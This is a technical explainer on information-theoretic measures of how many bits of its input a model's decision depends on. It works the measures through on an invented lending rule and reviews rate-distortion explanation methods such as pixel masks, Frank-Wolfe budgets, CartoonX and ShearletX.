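# Measuring how many bits of its input a model's decision depends on

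## What "how many bits of the input" can mean

Information-theoretic measures of input dependence express, in bits, how much of its input a machine-learning model uses to reach a decision, such as refusing a loan or flagging a scan. An auditor usually wants to know both this amount and which part of the input the decision depended on. Bits are an attractive unit for the amount because pixels and bank records have no other unit in common.

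Researchers have built several kinds of measure on the bit, a unit from information theory. Rate-distortion explanations search for a small part of an input that keeps the decision the same. Noise bottlenecks add noise inside a trained network to limit how much information passes. Description-length methods count the bits needed to transmit a list of decisions. Their figures for the same model can differ severalfold, even when each is calculated correctly, because "bits" refers to a different quantity in each method.

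### A lending rule with five features

A small invented lending rule is enough to show the differences. Each applicant has five features, x1 to x5, and each feature is either 1 or 0. Across the population the features behave like five separate tosses of a fair coin. The rule is:

approve if (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4 and x5); otherwise refuse.

There are 32 possible applicants, all equally common. Eight of them have 1s in both x1 and x2. Four have 1s in x3, x4 and x5. One applicant, 11111, belongs to both groups, so the rule approves 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of the 32. Applicant A (11000) meets the first condition and gets the loan, while applicant B (00000) meets neither and is refused.

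### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how uncertain a person is about an outcome when that person knows only the probabilities. His measure, the entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values x. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey: one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Shannon derived the formula from three plausible requirements on any measure of uncertainty, then played the derivation down. The real justification, he wrote, would lie in what the definitions imply.

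*Lecture Notes on Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) illustrates entropy with a guessing game. An unknown letter X is a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c or d with probability 1/8 each. A player who asks "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" needs 1.75 questions on average, which equals the letter's entropy, H(X). In general, the best strategy takes between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions on average.

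An applicant in the lending example has an entropy of 5 bits, one per coin toss. The decision has an entropy of

(11/32) log₂(32/11) + (21/32) log₂(32/21) = 0.928 bits.

That is a little under 1 bit because refusals are more common than approvals, so someone who always guesses "refused" is right about two-thirds of the time.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

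I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Take X as the applicant and Y as the decision. Someone who learns only that the rule approved an applicant still has 11 candidates to choose from, which is 3.46 bits of uncertainty. After a refusal there are 21 candidates, or 4.39 bits. The average, weighted by how often each decision occurs, is 4.072 bits, so the decision removes 5 − 4.072 = 0.928 bits.

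This is again the decision's entropy, which follows from a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*. The mutual information between two discrete variables is at most the smaller of their entropies, and equals it exactly when one variable is a deterministic function of the other. Under a fixed lending rule, the decision is such a function of the input. A variable with K possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ K, so a decision with K possible outcomes carries at most log₂ K bits about the input.

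### Rate and distortion

Entropy is the price of an exact description. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, worked out the price of an approximate one. Someone first chooses a distortion function d(x, z), which states the cost of receiving z when the source produced x, and a tolerance D for the average cost. The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all ways of producing Z from X whose average distortion is at most D.

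The rate-distortion function is the fewest bits per item that let a receiver rebuild the items to within a given tolerance. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, list the conditions for its formula: the samples are independent and come from one distribution, the sets of possible values are finite, distortion adds up across items, and items can be encoded together in long blocks.

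For the lending rule, the number of bits depends on what the receiver has to reconstruct and how often it may be wrong. Sending all five features without error takes 5 bits per applicant, while sending only the decision without error takes 0.928 bits. If the receiver may get 5% of decisions wrong, it needs 0.64 bits. At an error rate of 11/32 it needs none, because it can assume that every applicant was refused. These figures are averages over a long batch of applicants, and a single decision sent by itself still takes one whole bit.

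Furutanpey and Bunte argue that a minimum rate means little until someone states which predictions the message must support. To illustrate this, they rebuilt photographs of birds from the internal activations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at successive depths. The activations at each depth still led to the network's original classifications, but in the pictures rebuilt from a late block, a chestnut wing patch that distinguishes two blue species had faded. Classifiers fitted to tell those two species apart reached 93.3% accuracy from the activations and 82.5% from the rebuilt pictures. With 30 test photographs per species, the gap is six or seven birds, so its size is uncertain. Even without the experiment, the formula implies that the minimum rate depends on the task, because a different d gives a different R(D).

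### Description length

Entropy and R(D) both require known probabilities. An auditor more often has a list of past decisions but no probabilities, and description length can be applied directly to that list.

Grünwald begins *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* by observing that any regularity in data makes a shorter description of the data possible. He compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and by the entropy formula it compresses to roughly 7,200 bits.

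In its simplest form the method picks the hypothesis H, among a list of candidates, that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H), with L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

Here H is a hypothesis, not entropy, and D is the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data for someone who already has the hypothesis, which is smaller when the hypothesis assigns the data a higher probability.

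A code length is always relative to a stated method of description. Grünwald gives two reasons why defining the description length of data as the length of the shortest program that prints it fails in practice: no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence, and on small samples the result may depend on quirks of the programming language. Practical versions therefore restrict the permitted descriptions, so they miss some regularities. The term L(H) is also a problem, because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Some later codes, including sequential coding, have no separate term for the hypothesis.

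### Three quantities that share a unit

With these tools in hand, "how many bits of the input does the decision depend on?" splits into three questions.

**(a) The information that the decision carries about the input** is 0.928 bits for the lending rule. For any deterministic model it depends only on how often each decision occurs, so every rule that approves 11 of the 32 applicants scores 0.928, whichever features it uses. The label from an image classifier with 1,000 labels carries at most 10 bits of information about a photograph whose raw pixels may take up a million bits. This quantity is useful for privacy because it limits what an outsider can learn about an applicant, on average, from the decision on their application, but it is a poor guide to how much of the application mattered.

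**(b) The amount of one input that must be known to fix the decision.** This meaning relies on a sufficient set, which is a set of input features that, held at their actual values, keeps the decision the same whatever the other features are. For applicant A, x1 and x2 form a sufficient set because both are 1, and the rule then approves regardless of the rest. No single feature is sufficient. With only x1 fixed at 1, for example, only 9 of the 16 remaining combinations lead to approval. Fixing A's approval therefore takes two known features, which amount to 2 bits because each is a fair coin toss.

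The figure of 2 bits is higher than the 0.928 bits the decision carries partly because 0.928 is an average over approvals and rejections. Approvals are rarer, and a single approval narrows 32 applicants to 11, which is worth log₂(32/11) = 1.54 bits. The rest of the gap arises because a set of fixed features can only pick out applicants who share those values. Fixing x1 and x2 picks out 8 applicants, which takes log₂(32/8) = 2 bits, and leaves out the three whom the rule approves through the second condition alone.

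Applicant B's refusal also takes two features, one zero from each condition. Any of six pairs is enough, such as x1 with x3 or x2 with x5, so knowing how many features are needed doesn't tell us which ones they are.

Some papers on this quantity use Shannon's terms with a different meaning. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) define a rate-distortion function as the size of the smallest feature set that keeps the expected change in the model's score within a limit, and they acknowledge borrowing the term. Their rate is a number of features, which converts directly into bits in the lending example only because every feature there is an independent fair coin toss.

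**(c) The code length saved when decisions are predicted with a feature rather than without it.** Suppose a bank sends a long list of decisions to a regulator, and both know the rule's approval rates. Without any features, the list takes 0.928 bits per decision. If both also know each applicant's x1, they can use a code based on the approval rates of 9/16 when x1 is 1 and 1/8 when x1 is 0. That code takes 0.766 bits per decision, so x1 saves 0.162. Feature x3, which belongs to the harder condition, saves 0.028. Together, x1 and x2 save 0.521, well over twice what either saves alone, because the first condition requires both.

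The saving is an average over the population, and some applicants' decisions take more bits to send once the regulator knows x1. B's refusal takes 0.61 bits without x1 and 0.19 bits once the regulator knows that x1 is 0. For a refused applicant whose x1 is 1, the refusal needs 1.19 bits instead of 0.61, because knowing x1 made refusal look less likely. The sufficient set in (b) is a local explanation, which concerns one decision, while the code length in (c) is global, which means it concerns a model's decisions over a whole population.

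Comparing two other rules shows how much further the three quantities can differ. One lender approves whenever x1 is 1. Another approves whenever the number of 1s among the five features is odd. Each approves half of all applicants, so the decision carries exactly 1 bit under either rule. At the first lender, x1 alone fixes any decision, and knowing it saves the whole bit of code length. At the second, it takes all five features to fix a decision, because changing any one of them reverses it, and knowing only four saves no code length. An auditor who measured the code length saved by each feature separately would therefore miss that every decision there depends on all five.

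### When the number of bits is infinite

Every quantity above is finite for coin tosses, because they are discrete. Modellers usually treat incomes and pixel brightnesses as continuous, which can make mutual information infinite.

A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, each as random as a fair coin toss. The first ten digits of an exact copy carry ten bits of information about the number, and the whole copy carries infinitely many. This is the intuition behind a result in the MIT notes that the mutual information of a variable X with itself is H(X) if X is discrete and infinite otherwise.

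A neural network passes its input through hidden layers, which are intermediate lists of numbers. In an ordinary network, each layer is a deterministic function of the input. If that function gives different results for different inputs, the layer keeps all the information in the input, in altered form. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that, for continuous variables, the mutual information between an input and a continuous function of it is infinite. The proof uses the general definition of mutual information, which divides the range of each variable into finitely many cells, computes the information between cells, and takes the limit as the cells get finer. For a continuous function, the number of bits grows without bound. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) reaches the same conclusion using entropy. Mutual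 information is the entropy of the layer's activations minus their entropy once the input is known. Once the input is known, the activations have no spread, so the continuous version of their entropy is minus infinity, and subtracting it gives plus infinity.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reports that this condition holds for continuous inputs with many common activation functions (the curves a network applies to each number it computes), including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. The value is infinite for such networks whatever their weights, so it does not distinguish one from another. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls the measure vacuous for this reason.

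Switching from a continuous population to an actual dataset does not help much. Geiger notes that nearly every network gives distinct inputs distinct activations, so the mutual information equals the logarithm of the number of examples. A layer that receives 4,096 different inputs scores 12 bits, trained or not. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, acknowledge that computers store numbers with finite precision, so a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, but they expect that precision to be high enough that an analyst would still learn almost nothing from the figure.

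The final decision has finitely many possible values, so (a) is finite for any input. The problem still affects measurements inside the network, and it affects (b) whenever the answer has to be in bits. Holding an applicant's income at its exact value fixes infinitely many digits, even if the decision depends only on whether the income exceeds a threshold. There are three ways to get a finite number.

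One is noise. If X is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent Gaussian noise N blurs it, then

I(X; X + N) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²_X / σ²_N),

where the σ² terms are the variances of signal and noise. A signal with 15 times the variance of the noise carries 2 bits; with 255 times, it carries 4. As the noise shrinks, the figure grows without limit, so a number of bits means nothing without the noise level. It also matters whether the noise is really there. According to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), networks with built-in noise can train and predict about as well as deterministic ones. Noise added only for the measurement, as in a noise bottleneck, describes a blurred version of the model in service.

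Another is rounding, where an analyst sorts activations into bins and treats all values in a bin as equal. The risk is that the result depends on the bin size. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points from four equally common classes, which a layer has gathered into four clusters. Bins that each hold one whole cluster give 2 bits. Much larger bins put all the points together and give nearly 0 bits, while very small bins separate every point and give about 9.

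Lorenzen and colleagues describe a dispute that grew from such choices. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, using tanh and 30 bins, found that layers lost information about the input late in training. Saxe and colleagues, using ReLU and 100 bins, did not find this. Lorenzen and colleagues then trained networks whose activations could take only a few values, which let them compute the mutual information exactly. They found that only the last hidden layer lost information with tanh, and that no hidden layer did with ReLU. So the disagreement came partly from real differences between the networks, though they also confirmed that rounding after training can produce strong artefacts.

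The remaining option is to restrict the predictor. Usable information is how much a stated family of predictors can reduce code length by using a variable. Endless digits cause no problem if no predictor in the family can use them, and the saving on a list of decisions cannot exceed the entropy of those decisions. However, a low figure may reflect a weak family of predictors. For the lending rule, predictors limited to one feature can save at most 0.162 of the 0.928 bits, although the five features together determine every decision.

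### Which quantity answers which question

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value for the lending rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the decision | How uncertain is the decision before anyone sees the application? | 0.928 bits |
| (a) Mutual information between input and decision | How many bits about an applicant does the decision carry, on average? | 0.928 bits; at most 1 for any yes/no decision |
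| Classical rate-distortion function | How few bits per applicant let a receiver recover the decision at a stated error rate? | 0.928 bits with no errors; 0.64 with 5% errors |
| (b) Size of the smallest sufficient set | How much of this one application fixes its decision? | Two features for A; two for B |
| (c) Code length saved | How many bits per decision does knowing a feature save across the population? | 0.162 for x1; 0.028 for x3 |

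## Finding the smallest part of an input that keeps the decision

A sufficient set of features guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. This standard is hard to meet for a photograph or a scan, because some combination of the other pixels will probably change the label, even if no camera could produce it. Macdonald and colleagues relax the standard in their rate-distortion explanation method, which looks for a small set of features that keeps the model's output nearly the same on average when the other features take random values.

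### Keeping some features and drawing the rest

Suppose an input x has d features and a model Φ gives it a score between 0 and 1. An analyst picks a set S of features to keep, copies their values from x, and fills every other position with a random value from a replacement distribution. The model then scores the completed input, y. Over many such draws, the expected distortion is

D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

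or half the average squared change in the score. The rate-distortion function is

R(ε) = min |S|, over all sets S with D(S) ≤ ε,

which is the number of features in the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε.

If the model returns only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the decision flips and 0 when it doesn't, so D(S) is half the probability of a flip. A set is δ-sufficient if it keeps the decision the same with probability at least δ, which is true exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. For example, if the decision may flip in at most 5% of draws, the distortion D(S) can be at most 0.025.

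The lending rule from the previous section approves an applicant if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3, x4 and x5 are all 1. With fair coin tosses as the replacement distribution, its two applicants give these values:

| Applicant | Features held fixed | Probability that the decision stays the same | D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (00000), refused | none | 0.656 | 0.172 |
| B | x1 | 0.875 | 0.063 |
| B | x1 and x3 | 1 | 0 |
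| A (11000), approved | none | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| A | x3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A | x1 | 0.563 | 0.219 |
| A | x1 and x3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A | x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |

Once x1 is fixed at 0, applicant B can be approved only if x3, x4 and x5 all equal 1. That happens in one draw out of eight, so the refusal stands with probability 7/8. Fixing x3 at 0 as well makes the refusal certain. An auditor would therefore report that B's refusal depends on one feature at δ = 0.85, but on two if certainty is required.

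Fixing one of an applicant's actual values can make their actual decision look less likely. With nothing fixed, a random applicant is approved with probability 0.344. If the auditor fixes x3 at applicant A's value, 0, the probability drops to 0.25, because an applicant with x3 = 0 can't qualify through the second condition. This reduces the auditor's uncertainty about the decision from 0.928 to 0.811 bits, but it does so by making rejection more likely, although A was approved.

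At δ = 0.55, the set {x1} passes but the larger set {x1, x3} fails. This can't happen with strict sufficient sets, because adding a feature to one leaves it sufficient. When searching with δ below 1, adding features may not help, and a failing set may have a passing subset.

### A rate counted in features

In the lending rule, this count of features is also the number of bits, because each feature is an independent fair coin toss. In general, fixing the features in S at their actual values x_S selects a fraction P(x_S) of the population, which takes −log₂ P(x_S) bits. If the features are independent and each has 256 equally common values, as an idealised pixel might, the number of bits is 8 times the number of features.

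Outside such cases, the number of features doesn't convert to bits this way. Knowing that an applicant has a value shared by 90% of applicants gives 0.15 bits, and knowing that an applicant has the value shared by the other 10% gives 3.32 bits, but R(ε) counts each as one feature. An exact copy of a feature already in the set adds one to the count but no bits, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly copies of each other.

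The count also leaves out the bits needed to specify which features are in the set. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, describe the method as a game in which Alice has a photograph that a classifier labels "monkey". She may send Bob a limited number of its pixels, and he fills in the rest at random before running the same classifier. A real message would also have to give the pixels' positions. For 100 pixels from a small greyscale image of 784, the positions alone take about 427 bits. So a 100-pixel explanation is smaller than a 200-pixel one for the same kind of image, but it does not contain 100 bits, and comparing its size with that of an explanation that keeps 12 fields of a loan application is not meaningful.

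### Choosing the replacement distribution

D(S) depends on what fills the gaps, and researchers disagree about what should.

The simplest choice is a fixed value, such as black for a pixel. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when a mask covers all the others. Checking a set takes one run of the model, and the check is repeatable. But the result holds only for that masking value. If a lending auditor replaces missing features with 0, applicant B's refusal depends on no features, because B's application is already all zeros. If the auditor replaces them with 1, the refusal depends on two features. The 2025 paper also allows an empty explanation, which occurs when the fully masked image already has the original label.

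Replacing the rest of the input with random draws avoids relying on a single replacement value. In the original method, Macdonald and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a mean and variance estimated from the training images, and drew it independently of the pixels they kept. Independent draws test how the model responds to a feature regardless of what usually accompanies it, but they produce inputs unlike any real ones. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020) object in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* that a model may never have developed a proper decision boundary for such inputs. A large distortion may therefore reflect how the model handles unrealistic inputs, and reveal little about why it classified the real input as it did.

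Heiß and colleagues prefer to draw the missing features conditionally, from the distribution those features have among real inputs that share the kept values. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs or sounds, so in practice a generative model has to approximate it. They use an inpainting network, which fills gaps in an input, and train it against a second network that learns to distinguish its results from real data.

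In the lending rule, conditional and independent draws give identical answers because the five features are independent. The answers can differ when features are related. Suppose a lender's program approves applicants when x1 is 1 and reads nothing else, and the records also contain x6, an exact copy of x1. An auditor holds only x6 fixed for an approved applicant. With conditional draws, x1 always equals x6, so approval is certain and x6 counts as a sufficient set even though the program never reads it. With independent draws, x1 is 1 half the time, as often as when nothing is fixed. If x6 records membership of a protected group, an auditor using conditional draws would correctly report that membership predicts the decision perfectly among the applicants, while one using independent draws would correctly report that it has no effect on the program's decision.

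Independent draws have the opposite problem, because they can distinguish rules that agree on every real applicant. Suppose a second lender approves applicants when x1 and x6 are both 1. Since x1 and x6 always match in real applicants, the two lenders make the same decisions, and conditional draws give the same result for both. With independent draws, x1 is enough to fix an approval at the first lender, while the second needs both features. That difference comes only from applicants whose x1 and x6 disagree, and no real applicant is like that. If the second rule came out of a training process, nothing in the data would have favoured it over the first.

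The researchers who developed rate-distortion explanations have argued both for and against inpainting networks. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, decided against them, although three of the five authors also co-wrote the paper by Heiß and colleagues. They worry that an inpainter's biases can make an explanation ambiguous. If the inpainter adds a car whenever there is a traffic light, an explanation that leaves out the car could mean either that the car didn't matter or that the inpainter put it back. They accepted unrealistic noise to keep the procedure transparent. Macdonald and colleagues also use Gaussian noise in their Frank-Wolfe paper, arguing that replacements fitted more closely to the data can hide a classifier's reasoning, and cite Janzing and colleagues (2020) in support. In a more general treatment, *A Rate-Distortion Framework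 for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) leave the choice open but repeat the warning about undeveloped regions.

Independent draws seem the better default for auditing what a program reads, since conditional draws can make a feature seem to matter when the program never reads it. Conditional draws are right for a claim about which applicants the program will refuse, provided the generative model is good. Running both takes little extra computation when a lender's records have a few dozen fields. A feature that suffices under conditional draws but not under independent ones may be a proxy for another feature, which is often what the auditor was looking for.

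Heiß and colleagues found that the values used to replace unselected inputs can change which inputs appear most influential, even when the prediction is the same. Their network estimates radio signal strength across a city from the positions of transmitters, a few measurements and a map with some buildings missing. In one case it correctly predicted a shadow of weak signal behind a building missing from its map, and the researchers looked for the measurements and buildings that had led to this. When they replaced all the unselected measurements with estimates from a second model, which predicts a strong signal where its input shows no building, the most influential inputs were the weak measurements in the shadow. When they replaced only 2.5% this way and set the rest to zero, strong measurements just in front of the building also became influential. They interpreted the first result as the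 evidence for a shadow, and the second as the evidence for a shadow of limited size.

### Measuring the change, and choosing what to keep

The analyst also decides what counts as a change in the output. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.5. If replacing some features moves a score from 0.95 to 0.60, the distortion is 0.061, but the applicant is still refused. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 has a distortion of only 0.0002, but it turns a refusal into an approval. Someone contesting a refusal cares about whether the decision changes. But a yes/no decision gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so gradient-based methods measure the change in the score instead.

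In a classifier, "the score" can mean either the raw number that the last layer usually produces for each class or the probability that a function called softmax computes from those numbers. Adding the same constant to every raw number leaves the probabilities, and hence the classifier's behaviour, unchanged. A distortion measured on the probabilities is unaffected by such a shift, as Kolek and colleagues point out in their general treatment, but one measured on the raw number for the predicted class is affected. The choice among measures based on probabilities may matter less. The cartoon-explanation paper by Kolek and colleagues compares four of them, including squared distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and reports no significant effect on the explanations, though the comparison was made by eye.

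The choice of units also matters. An address stored in four columns can count as four features or one. Heiß and colleagues masked whole buildings in their radio maps because a single pixel of a building means nothing by itself. The cartoon paper gives a toy example in which a classifier responds to the angle of a point in the plane but not to its distance from the centre. Fixing either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate leaves a large distortion, but in polar coordinates fixing the angle alone is enough. A small explanation may therefore exist in one description of the input and not in another, so R(ε) depends on the description as well as the model.

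Heiß and colleagues tested whether a classifier of musical instruments relies on the magnitudes or the phases of a sound's Fourier transform. The transform describes a sound by its frequencies, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). They treated all the magnitudes as one feature and all the phases as another. For each instrument, they searched for the probabilities of keeping each feature that best balanced distortion against size, averaged over all its samples. The optimal probability of keeping the phases was 0.999 or more for eight of the ten instruments, but zero for strings. The magnitudes were dispensable for guitars and keyboards, with optimal probabilities of 0.0 and 0.003.

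These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The inpainter had not fully converged in training, though Heiß and colleagues judged its output satisfactory. A value near zero for guitar magnitudes could mean that the classifier hardly uses them, or that the inpainter can reconstruct them from the phases. Mallet instruments scored low on both features (0.005 and 0.217) because even repainting the whole sound changed the raw score too little to outweigh the penalty for keeping any of it. Heiß and colleagues conclude that measuring distortion with raw scores requires adjusting the penalty from case to case.

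### Replacing the search with gradient descent

A computer can try all 32 subsets of five features, but not all 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of the pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the smallest set that keeps the decision in general. They use a heuristic with no guarantee instead.

Its first step swaps the set for a mask s, which gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. The completed input becomes a blend,

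yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the random replacement. A value of 1 keeps the feature and a value of 0 replaces it. The method then minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁,

in which ‖s‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the mask's entries. A larger penalty λ gives a sparser mask. Because the mask is continuous, gradient descent can adjust all its entries at once.

Each adjustment needs the expected distortion, which is an average over infinitely many random completions. Macdonald and colleagues avoid sampling by splitting it in two:

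D(s) = ½ (Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½ Var[Φ(y)].

Only the mean and variance of the output are needed. A technique called assumed density filtering estimates them by carrying a mean and a variance through the network one layer at a time. The blended input has mean sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)E[nᵢ] and variance (1 − sᵢ)²Var[nᵢ]. A linear layer, with weights W and offsets b, turns a mean μ into Wμ + b and a covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ, both exactly. The trouble starts with the activation function. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns a bell curve into something that is no longer a bell curve. The method computes the mean and variance of the result and carries on as if it were Gaussian. For one activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is

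σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ),

where f and F are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. An activation with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, leaves the ReLU with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

Full covariance matrices are too large for most networks, so one variant ignores all correlations between activations and another keeps a compressed version of the covariance (rank 30 in the experiments). The errors from these approximations may build up over the layers, and the method does not bound them. An auditor can partly make up for this by rounding the mask to a set of features and estimating that set's distortion from fresh random draws. If the distortion is ε, the size of the set is an upper limit on R(ε), subject to sampling error.

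Rounding also matters because a mask with many intermediate values has no clear number of features, and its sum doesn't show how many bits it lets through. An entry of 0.5, for example, passes on a weakened, noisy version of a feature. If the feature and its replacement are equally variable, the formula for Gaussian noise in the previous section shows that a mask value of 0.5 lets through half a bit, 0.9 lets through 3.2 bits, and 1 lets through infinitely many. These values add only 0.5, 0.9 and 1 to the l1 norm. One remedy is to optimise the probability of keeping each feature, as Heiß and colleagues did, so that the search favours masks whose entries are all 0 or 1.

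Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network with 99% test accuracy, and on colour photographs from STL-10, using a network with 93.5%. They compared it with seven other ways of ranking pixels by relevance, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. For each ranking, they started from random noise, restored the image's original pixels in ranked order, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score returned to its original value. They averaged the results over 50 images from each collection, with 512 random starting points per digit and 64 per photograph.

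On the digits, distortion fell fastest with the rate-distortion ranking. For one image of a six, the mask highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On the photographs, the method led only while few pixels were restored, and other rankings achieved lower distortion once more were restored. Macdonald and colleagues expected this, since a sparse mask gives little information about the order of the pixels it discards. The test also measures nearly the same quantity that their method, unlike the others, minimises. Their method's lead therefore shows that the optimisation works, but is weaker evidence that the selected pixels explain the decision better in any other sense. They tuned the settings, including λ, on a single image from each collection.

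### A fixed budget in place of a penalty

The penalty λ is awkward for an auditor, who can't tell in advance how many features a given value will keep. The same λ may produce a large mask for one applicant and a small one for another. In the Frank-Wolfe version, Macdonald and colleagues drop the penalty and set a budget k instead:

minimise D(s), subject to ‖s‖₁ ≤ k and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, suits this kind of problem. At each step it uses the gradient of the distortion to find the k features that would reduce the distortion fastest, then moves the current mask part of the way towards one that keeps only those k features, each at full strength. Both masks are within the budget, so every blend of them is too. The budget limits the sum of the mask's values, so 200 features at half strength also fit within k = 100. The steps get shorter as the algorithm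 proceeds, and it stops after at most 2,000 steps.

Macdonald and colleagues reused the networks, the 50 images per collection and the pixel-restoring test from the original paper. Masks for larger budgets mostly added pixels to the masks for smaller ones. This is reassuring, because a mask that changed completely between k = 100 and k = 150 would be hard to present as the basis of a decision. In the photograph of a monkey, the masks for small budgets covered parts of the face and body, and those for larger budgets extended over more of the body and the tail. The old penalty had amounted to very different budgets in the two collections. Its masks most resembled those for k = 100 on the digits (13% of the 784 pixels) and k = 2,000 on the photographs (1.3% of the 150,528 colour values).

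Each mask did well at its own budget and less well at others. Averaging the masks from a range of budgets gave a ranking that came close to the best single mask at every budget, and on the photographs it beat the original method throughout. Another variant optimises the ranking directly and did best on the digits. But it stores a table with a row and a column for every feature, which would mean more than 22 billion entries for the photographs, so the researchers didn't try it on them.

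Using the same k for every case makes the cases comparable. With k = 3 for every refused applicant, an auditor can see for which applicants three fields are nearly enough to determine the refusal and for which they are far from enough. The researchers report that finding an accurate mask takes only a few steps and can be done in seconds.

### CartoonX and the move away from pixels

Pixel masks for photographs tend to be scattered specks. CartoonX, a method by Kolek and colleagues, applies the same optimisation to wavelet coefficients instead. A wavelet is a small wave-shaped pattern with a position, a scale and an orientation, and any image is a sum of wavelets, each multiplied by a coefficient. A few coarse wavelets can cover a large smooth area, while sharp detail takes many fine ones. Penalising the number of coefficients therefore favours a simplified picture with smooth regions and a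 few crisp edges, like a cartoon.

The algorithm starts with a mask that keeps every coefficient. At each of 2,000 steps, it draws 64 samples of Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at each scale, blends them in according to the mask, and turns the results back into images for the classifier. It then adjusts the mask to reduce the average change in the classifier's output plus λ times the mask's l1 norm. Because it uses sampling instead of assumed density filtering, the method works with any model that provides gradients.

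A CartoonX explanation is an image meant to keep the classification, and it has to be read differently from a heat map. CartoonX keeps detail sharp where it was important to the classifier and smooths out the rest. In a photograph labelled "sports car", for example, it blurred a second vehicle and some dogs. A black region is ambiguous because it may have been black in the original.

The choice of units changes what an explanation includes as well as how it looks. In their general treatment, Kolek and colleagues applied pixel masks and CartoonX to the same photograph of a snail with the same classifier. The pixel mask marked the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX kept the shell without the head. Each mask is optimized for low distortion under its own noise, so the photograph may have more than one small set that is enough to keep the decision, much as any of six pairs of features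 fixes applicant B's refusal.

Kolek and colleagues compared CartoonX with pixel masks and established methods for ranking pixels, using 100 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each method, they kept the highest-ranked coefficients or pixels, randomised the rest and measured the distortion. As they kept more, distortion initially fell fastest for CartoonX. CartoonX ranks wavelet coefficients rather than pixels, so they also tested randomly chosen coefficients, which did no better than randomly chosen pixels. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any wavelet coefficient preserves more of the image than a pixel does. However, a well-chosen coefficient can still describe a whole patch of sky, so keeping the same percentage of coefficients and pixels does not mean keeping the same amount of the image.

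Kolek and colleagues' case studies are of images that the classifier got wrong. It labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX version the man appears to be holding a baby. It labelled a picture of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair as "Egyptian cat", and the CartoonX version joins the dog's head to parts of the chair, forming something like a cat. These explanations are suggestive, and Kolek and colleagues phrase the first one cautiously. They did not confirm either with an experiment, such as changing the man's pose and classifying the photograph again. They also show a set of failures, in which the explanation can't be interpreted.

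Replacing the adaptive noise with zeros gave much less meaningful explanations, so the choice of replacement matters here as well. The method is also slow. With only 16 noise samples per step, an explanation took 45.10 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 34.09 seconds for a pixel mask and 0.48 seconds for Integrated Gradients, a popular method that needs no search.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, later criticised CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret. Keeping coarse wavelets adds little to CartoonX's penalty, so the optimiser can leave them in even when they don't affect the classifier's decision. Their successor method, ShearletX, adds a second penalty, on the brightness that remains in the picture, which clears these areas. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets,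 which are elongated patterns that follow edges, so fewer of them are needed to represent an edge.

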